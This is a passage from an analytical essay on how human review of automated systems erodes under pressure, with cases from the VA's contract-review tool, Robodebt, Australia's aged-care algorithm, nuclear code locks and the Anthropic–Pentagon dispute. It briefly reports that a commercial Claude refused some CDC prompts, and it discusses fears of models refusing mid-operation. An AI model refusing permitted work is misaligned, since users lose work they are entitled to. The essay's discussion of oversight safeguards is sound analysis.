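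The model made serious mistakes. It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Lavingia had told it to spare direct patient care but had not explained how the VA works or which services the law requires. ProPublica found that it had marked an internet service contract for cancellation.

Lavingia admitted that the code was flawed and said he would never recommend that anyone simply follow its output. He said he only passed a list to VA employees, who corrected errors, and that nobody cancelled a contract "without human review". The VA's press secretary said that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. This defence is reasonable in principle, because a team of 25 could spend an hour on each of 2,000 flagged contracts in two working weeks. A crude filter might even have given people time to read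 the contracts that mattered.

It is unclear whether they did so. Some employees told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. Earlier that year, before Lavingia arrived, staff sometimes had only hours to defend a contract, and one email limited them to 255 characters, or about 40 words. Those conditions predate his list and don't show how the department handled it. ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen flagged contracts, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research, but did not establish that the tool caused the cancellations. Two senators asked the VA's inspector general to investigate, ProPublica reported.

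The VA said in June that it was still reviewing its contracts, long after the 30-day deadline. So the deadline seems to have affected how carefully the tool was built more than how long the VA had to decide. It also gave officials a reason to promise human review of a tool they might otherwise have rejected, which is what Green warned about.

The VA's tool differed from Robodebt and MiDAS in how it failed. Robodebt's averaging rule made the same mistake every time, so lawyers could spot it in a written proposal before anyone had run the software. Once the Australian government conceded, it could also find everyone whose debt was based on an average. A language model like the VA's may misread one contract and get the next one right, and nobody can tell from its instructions which ones it will misread. Finding its mistakes requires someone to check at least a sample of its answers against the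 documents.

The motive for automating applies more directly to language models. Officials promised results that their staff could not produce by hand in time, so they needed software just to make the promise look achievable. Language models can read contracts and letters, not only columns of figures, so ministers could now make such promises about far more kinds of work.

### Australia removes an override again

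In November 2025, two years after the Royal Commission reported, Australia took the decision on older people's level of ongoing home support away from officials in another programme. Assessors visit older people and enter their needs into the Integrated Assessment Tool, which sets the level. ANAO, the national audit office, calls the tool a rules-based algorithm, and the responsible minister has denied that it contains any AI. A written instruction in papers released by the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) told assessors that they "should not use the override function" to change someone's level of ongoing home support, though they could still override the tool to recommend certain short-term or residential care.

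Consultants who reviewed the tool's trial data had advised running such a system for a period without letting it directly determine funding. An important condition of their opinion was that a person could make the final decision.

The link to political pressure is weaker than in Robodebt. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate hearing learned the government had decided before the 2024–25 budget to remove the override, so officials had more than a year to prepare. The department's stated reason was that two people with the same needs should get the same support. This is a serious argument, since assessors can be arbitrary too, and with a limited budget, generosity to one person may delay help for another. But an assessor who notices something the questions don't cover can no longer act on it.

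In July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override. The government opposed it, so it would not become law, but AAP reported that the minister conceded a review in extenuating circumstances. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that in October the Ombudsman's office found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not complied with two recommendations from the Robodebt inquiry, on explaining automated decisions and on auditing them. Yesil's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) reports that a Senate committee also called for a human override in November.

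Nobody, including the Ombudsman's office, has measured how often the tool is wrong. Aged Care Guide (2026) reports that 132 requests for review led to a changed or cancelled decision and 92 did not, while more than 300 others were withdrawn or had no legal standing. People who believe the tool got their case wrong are more likely to ask for a review, so these numbers can't give an error rate for everyone else.

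### How long it took to bring people back

| | Automation took over | What changed it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | October 2013 | The agency ended automatic fraud findings in August 2015 | 22 months |
| Robodebt | September 2016 (full launch) | The government stopped relying on averages in November 2019 | 3 years 2 months |
| Aged-care tool | November 2025 | A limited review route is due in January 2027 | 14 months, without a general override |

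In Michigan, trained staff took over all fraud decisions before lawmakers or a court required it. The legislature then made the change harder to undo by passing *Enrolled House Bill No. 4982* (2016) at the end of that year. The bill required additional notice and examination before a fraud finding and barred the state's unemployment agency from using averaged quarterly wages to reduce benefits. A federal lawsuit ended in February 2017 with an agreement that put the new practices in writing, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The settlement secured human review more than three years after MiDAS launched.

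Compensation took much longer. The agency said in August 2017 that it was refunding $20.8 million, but victims waited nearly nine years for a separate $20 million settlement. Complaints also continued after review was restored. In 2021 a lawyer told Bridge Michigan that people still called him every day with problems like the earlier ones.

Courts were slow partly because each person had to find out what had happened and challenge it. Robodebt's notices did not explain how the software had calculated the debt. When a recipient won, the department could settle that case and keep the rule, so hundreds of thousands of people waited for a ruling that applied to all of them.

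### Decisions with a date and a signature

Drift explains these cases less well than it explains Challenger, because governments changed the written procedure. In Australia, ministers approved a new process with a start date and an expected saving, and a decade later the health department wrote the loss of the aged-care override into a manual. The Pentagon's cuts to its civilian-protection staff were also a policy decision.

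Robodebt's later years look a little more like drift, since the department treated each tribunal defeat as a separate problem, as NASA did with its damaged seals. But NASA's engineers mostly believed their own explanations, whereas the Royal Commission found it "not credible" that anyone closely involved in Robodebt had believed the averaging problem was gone by the time the proposal reached cabinet.

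The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* examined a better example of a gap that nobody seems to have chosen. Parliament had changed the law, but the department had not updated its automated system for cancelling welfare payments to match, and it may have cancelled some people's payments unlawfully.

The emergency argument hardly applies to Robodebt. Some of the supposed debts were about five years old, so spending a few more weeks asking an employer for payslips would have cost the public almost nothing. The delay was a problem only for the savings forecast. The department also had no rival threatening to take over its work. It did share one incentive with a company that seldom has to compensate its customers, because it could count every debt as a saving and leave the recipient with the burden of disproving it.

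## Which safeguards hold under pressure?

Australian officials had legal warnings about Robodebt for five years but stopped using income averaging only after two recipients had taken them to court. A warning is easy to ignore in a hurry because ignoring it has no immediate consequences. A company can also drop its own promise just by rewriting it. Other safeguards are harder to get around, because someone who wants to skip a check may have to defeat a lock, change a statute, replace a supplier or ask a superior for a waiver.

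### Locks that need a code from elsewhere

In late 1960, members of Congress touring NATO bases in Europe found American nuclear bombs loaded on allied aircraft, with little more than an American sentry and his rifle to stop anyone from taking off with them. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO.

The lock sits inside the weapon and interrupts the circuit that arms it. A crew can load the bomb, fly it and drop it, but it will not produce a nuclear explosion unless someone has entered a code, which higher headquarters releases only with an authorised order. Designers buried the lock deep in the mechanism, and one of them, quoted in a 1989 essay by Dan Caldwell and Peter Zimmerman, compared bypassing it to "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end". Later versions also disable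 the weapon after several wrong attempts.

This safeguard prevents the crew from arming the bomb even if they are frightened, inattentive or certain that war has begun. By contrast, the last safeguard at the Patriot battery that shot down Nathan White's jet was an officer's memory of which mode the launchers were in.

But a coded lock depends on the people who choose its code. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote that Strategic Air Command had set the similar locks on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros and left them that way until 1977. He said crews had to confirm, as part of their checklist, that nobody had dialled in any other digit. By his account, the generals worried less about an unauthorised launch than about a code that failed to arrive in time. An intruder with five guesses at a random eight-digit code has a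 one in 20 million chance of opening the lock, but the lock gives almost no protection when every crew knows the code.

Foreign Policy reported in January 2014 that the Air Force had denied the story to Congress, saying that nobody had ever used eight zeros to enable a Minuteman. Read narrowly, the denial could be true even if Blair is right, because no crew has ever had to enable one of these missiles for a real attack. Blair had served on a launch crew, which gives his account considerable weight, but neither side has produced a checklist or an order that would settle the matter. Even a known code would not have let one person start a war, because a launch also needed officers in more than one underground post to turn their keys.

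Similar locks would be easy to build into AI systems. A company can keep the password to its live database away from a coding agent, so that the agent can't delete anything until a second person supplies the password. This works even if an automated check misjudges the command. Such locks suit tasks that can safely wait at least an hour. A drone that needs a code by radio before it can attack can't do so once the enemy jams the signal, which is why both armies in Ukraine moved toward drones that can attack without one.

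### Laws, and laws that have not started

EU legislators postponed the duty of human oversight before it had ever applied, even though a statute is slow to change and they had to vote on it in public. For uses such as hiring and public benefits, they moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as machinery, they moved it from August 2027 to August 2028. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready. That is a fair reason for some delay, though it doesn't rule out the industry pressure that EDRi blames. A law is probably easiest to postpone before any company has hired reviewers or anyone has relied on its protection.

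Article 14 of the EU AI Act is unusually specific about systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features. Their users may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Under this rule, Detroit's police would have needed that confirmation before arresting the wrong man. But police, border and asylum authorities can skip the second check where national or EU law considers it disproportionate, and they are among the users most likely to be under time pressure. The Act also excludes defence altogether, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*.

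American law sets no general minimum of human involvement in lethal force. Congress has come closest on nuclear weapons. Its defence act for 2025 states as national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use them. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill that would bar the Pentagon from killing with autonomous weapons unless a person authorises it. A Senate panel has since approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The rules still need votes in both chambers and the president's signature.

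The wording of such a law would matter as much as its passage. If it required only that a person authorise each strike, the attack on the school in Minab would have complied, as would every strike Israeli officers approved after spending 20 seconds on a name from Lavender. A stricter law could require someone to check the age of the intelligence, or cap the number of targets per reviewer. Commanders would resist either rule much harder than a simple authorisation requirement, because it would slow them down.

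International law has moved more slowly still. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers, met in Geneva to review it. During the conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross urged them to act in its statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026). By the midpoint, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The treaty has 128 parties (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026), but they decide by consensus, so a few can block the rest.

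States at a UN arms conference could not agree to start negotiating a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026) reports that a group of experts will keep drafting rules until 2028 and will recommend whether the text should be binding. By then the trials over Zaporizhzhia and Crimea may be two years old. States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere without the objectors, as they did for landmines, but it would not bind the armies furthest ahead.

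### The contract between Anthropic and the Pentagon

An AI supplier can write a limit into a government contract even where no law covers that use of AI. Anthropic did so, and in 2026 the limit led to a public fight with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

The fullest account of the facts is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The terms for military users always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and for a long time nobody objected. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow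 all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Hegseth's AI strategy requires an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree |
| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth bars military contractors from doing business with the company |
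| 3–4 March | The Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington, D.C. |
| 26 March | The California court provisionally blocks the government's measures |
| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the designation |
| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | The appeals court rules for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
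| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision, given the harm a mistake could do. It also said that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

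The Pentagon's main argument was about who controls military decisions. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, who negotiated for him, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. For anyone who accepts the emergency argument, having to call the company during an attack is a problem. Thayer (2026) makes the same case more mildly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the administration. Thayer writes that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations.

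Michael also warned of hidden backdoors and of Anthropic disabling Claude in the middle of a war. These claims failed in the California court. Anthropic can't see the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. On 4 March, after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract draft, writing "we are very close here".

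Judge Rita Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids, and had denied it a hearing. The government couldn't show that the matter was urgent enough to justify skipping the hearing. The supply chain law also required Hegseth to find that no less intrusive measure would work, but the record doesn't mention any that he considered. Congress had written those steps to restrain a secretary acting in haste, and Hegseth skipped some of them. Lin provisionally blocked the measures about three weeks after the designation, but her final ruling took another five months.

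The appeals court was ruling on a second designation, made under a different statute. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. This worry is better founded than the one about a backdoor, because a model can refuse a request without anyone at Anthropic intervening. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude had refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

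War also affected the courts. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, saying it would not lightly override the Pentagon's judgement during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court weighed the risk of financial harm to one company against judges managing how the military gets vital technology.

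So only one of the two designations still stands. Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, though Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). By 20 November, the full appeals court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. Morse argued that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favored the executive.

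Anthropic could not enforce the contract's limits or see whether the military was keeping to them, and no ruling will fix either weakness. The United States attacked Iran the day after Trump's order, while Claude was still running inside Maven under a six-month phase-out. If anyone broke the terms during those weeks, Anthropic would not have known.

The Pentagon could also change suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many others and that none had raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the break. Constantin reports that by 10 September the Pentagon had moved 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic. The rest was due to follow by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic kept its promise and lost the customer, much as the competition argument predicts. If the Pentagon's contracts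 with its other suppliers follow Hegseth's strategy, they allow any lawful use.

### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

Without a contractual limit, the main American restraint is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The directive requires a special review of weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it. Before approving it, they must check, among other things, that commanders can exercise appropriate judgement and that testing has been realistic.

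The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from this review. The most important are supervised systems that defend a ship or base against attacks too fast or too numerous for a crew to handle one by one, as Patriot's automatic mode was built to do. For weapons that aren't exempt, the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review if there is an urgent military need, but not the separate legal review.

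Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 revision of the directive, said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the dangers. Both descriptions are accurate. The directive is a procedure for approving weapons carefully, and it helps only if officials sometimes reject a weapon or send it back for more tests.

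The Pentagon has published no list of weapons that passed the review, failed it or received a waiver, so outsiders cannot judge how often the review holds under pressure. The waiver has a sensible purpose, since an army under attack may need a weapon before the review is complete. But the deputy secretary who grants it works for the secretary who wants the weapon, and the clause sets no expiry date. Because the directive is policy rather than statute, Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can apparently waive parts of it too.

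President Trump's June 2026 memorandum ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and, as CSIS notes, requires a review every year. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but no new text seems to have been published, so the 2023 version is the latest publicly available. An annual review could help if officials used it to study the year's mistakes. But the memorandum's stated aim is to keep pace with what AI can do, which makes each review more likely to loosen the directive.

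### Company promises with an exit

AI companies have made their own promises, mostly about which models they will train and release. These promises show how companies write rules they expect to come under pressure, though they don't govern how carefully customers review a model's output.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, sets out the safeguards a dangerous model needs before release. OpenAI says it "may adjust" these requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". Under the framework's conditions, the company would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

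The reasoning is that once one company has released a dangerous system, another company's restraint protects nobody. This is largely right for harms that anyone can cause with whichever model is least protected, but wrong for harms that come from a company's own model misbehaving in its customers' systems, because a second unsafe model would harm more people. The clause also lets the least careful company set the standard. If OpenAI's safeguards would stop 95% of misuse attempts and a rival's would stop 40%, OpenAI could lower its own to 41% and still meet the clause's last condition.

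OpenAI doesn't appear to have invoked the clause, and when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra its own bar held without any outsider insisting.

Anthropic went further in changing its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Since 2023 the policy had committed the company to pause if a model became dangerous before adequate safeguards were ready. In version 3, published on 24 February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to pause alone. It argues that if one developer stopped while others went ahead with weak protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models.

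Anthropic published this on the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum. In the same week, it dropped its promise to pause because of its competitors and lost a large customer because it refused to drop its two limits on military use. The difference may be that it could survive without that customer's business, whereas a pause could have made it fall behind its competitors. A cynic would add that the promise to pause was still hypothetical. Anthropic made both decisions alone, and nobody outside the company could have vetoed either.

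### Asking for a rule that binds everyone

If a company drops a promise because of its competitors, the obvious remedy is to bind the competitors too. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. One reason to involve a government is that private agreements between the companies to slow down could violate antitrust law.

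In November Amodei, who opposes a general pause, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require frontier companies to assess risks, let outsiders test their models and accept evaluators on their premises, and it would let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

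The waiting period bears most directly on human review. A laboratory that uses a new model to help develop its successor is deploying an AI system whose faults its staff barely know. Sixty days would give them some time to find out how it fails, and a rival under the same rule could not use those days to get ahead. The waiting period would delay deployment, whereas Hegseth wants to speed it up, with the newest models in military use within 30 days of release.

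Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry's leaders write rules that keep others out. The criticism has some merit where the rules impose fixed costs. If compliance took $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, and a challenger with $500 million would spend 10%. The waiting period, however, holds back whoever has the strongest model and gives the others time to catch up. Congress could reduce the burden on smaller developers by exempting them until their models reach a dangerous level.

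The proposal suits Anthropic, but that does not prove it is bad for everyone else. None of it is law, however, so it has not been tested under pressure. The American government would also have to persuade China to go along with it, or accept that American companies will cite competition from China as they now cite competition from one another.

### Features that make a check harder to drop

The safeguards that lasted longest tended to need the consent of someone who was not under the same pressure. A bomber crew can't supply its own code. The Federal Court did not share the Australian department's savings target, and Judge Lin was not running a war. When the people under pressure can release themselves, as with the *Preparedness Framework* or a waiver from the deputy secretary, the safeguard depends on their restraint. But an outsider may be slow, badly informed or impossible to reach, which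 is partly why the Pentagon objected to asking Anthropic for exceptions. It might have accepted an officer on call at another headquarters more readily than a supplier.

An expiry date should also help, because officials then have to act to keep a waiver rather than to end it. Suppose an agency grants ten emergency waivers a year. If they never lapse, 50 are in force after five years. If each lasts 90 days, only two or three are in force at any time, and an official who wants to keep one must explain why the emergency is still going on. Renewal can become routine, so the renewing body would need to see how many errors got through while the waiver was in force. There is little direct evidence that expiry dates help. The closest case here is the EU's fixed starting dates, which legislators moved.

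The third feature is a deterrent to bypassing the check. Designers made the nuclear lock so hard to bypass that entering the code was far easier. The Pentagon took about seven months to change suppliers, which was inconvenient but did not stop it. Publicity is a milder deterrent. OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment, whereas the Pentagon can grant a waiver without telling the public. Paying reviewers for catching planted errors is also a small deterrent, because those who skim earn less.

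These conclusions rest on a handful of cases, most of which came to light because something had gone wrong or someone had sued. A waiver that a deputy secretary refused would have left no public trace. The cases also differ in too many ways to show why a safeguard held. Permissive action links may have worked because they need outside consent, because they are hard to bypass, or because no American crew ever tried to use a weapon without orders. Nobody has compared similar organisations with and without an expiry date on their waivers. The Pentagon could start by publishing, after a year's delay if necessary, how many waivers it granted under the directive, how long each lasted and what went wrong while each was in force.
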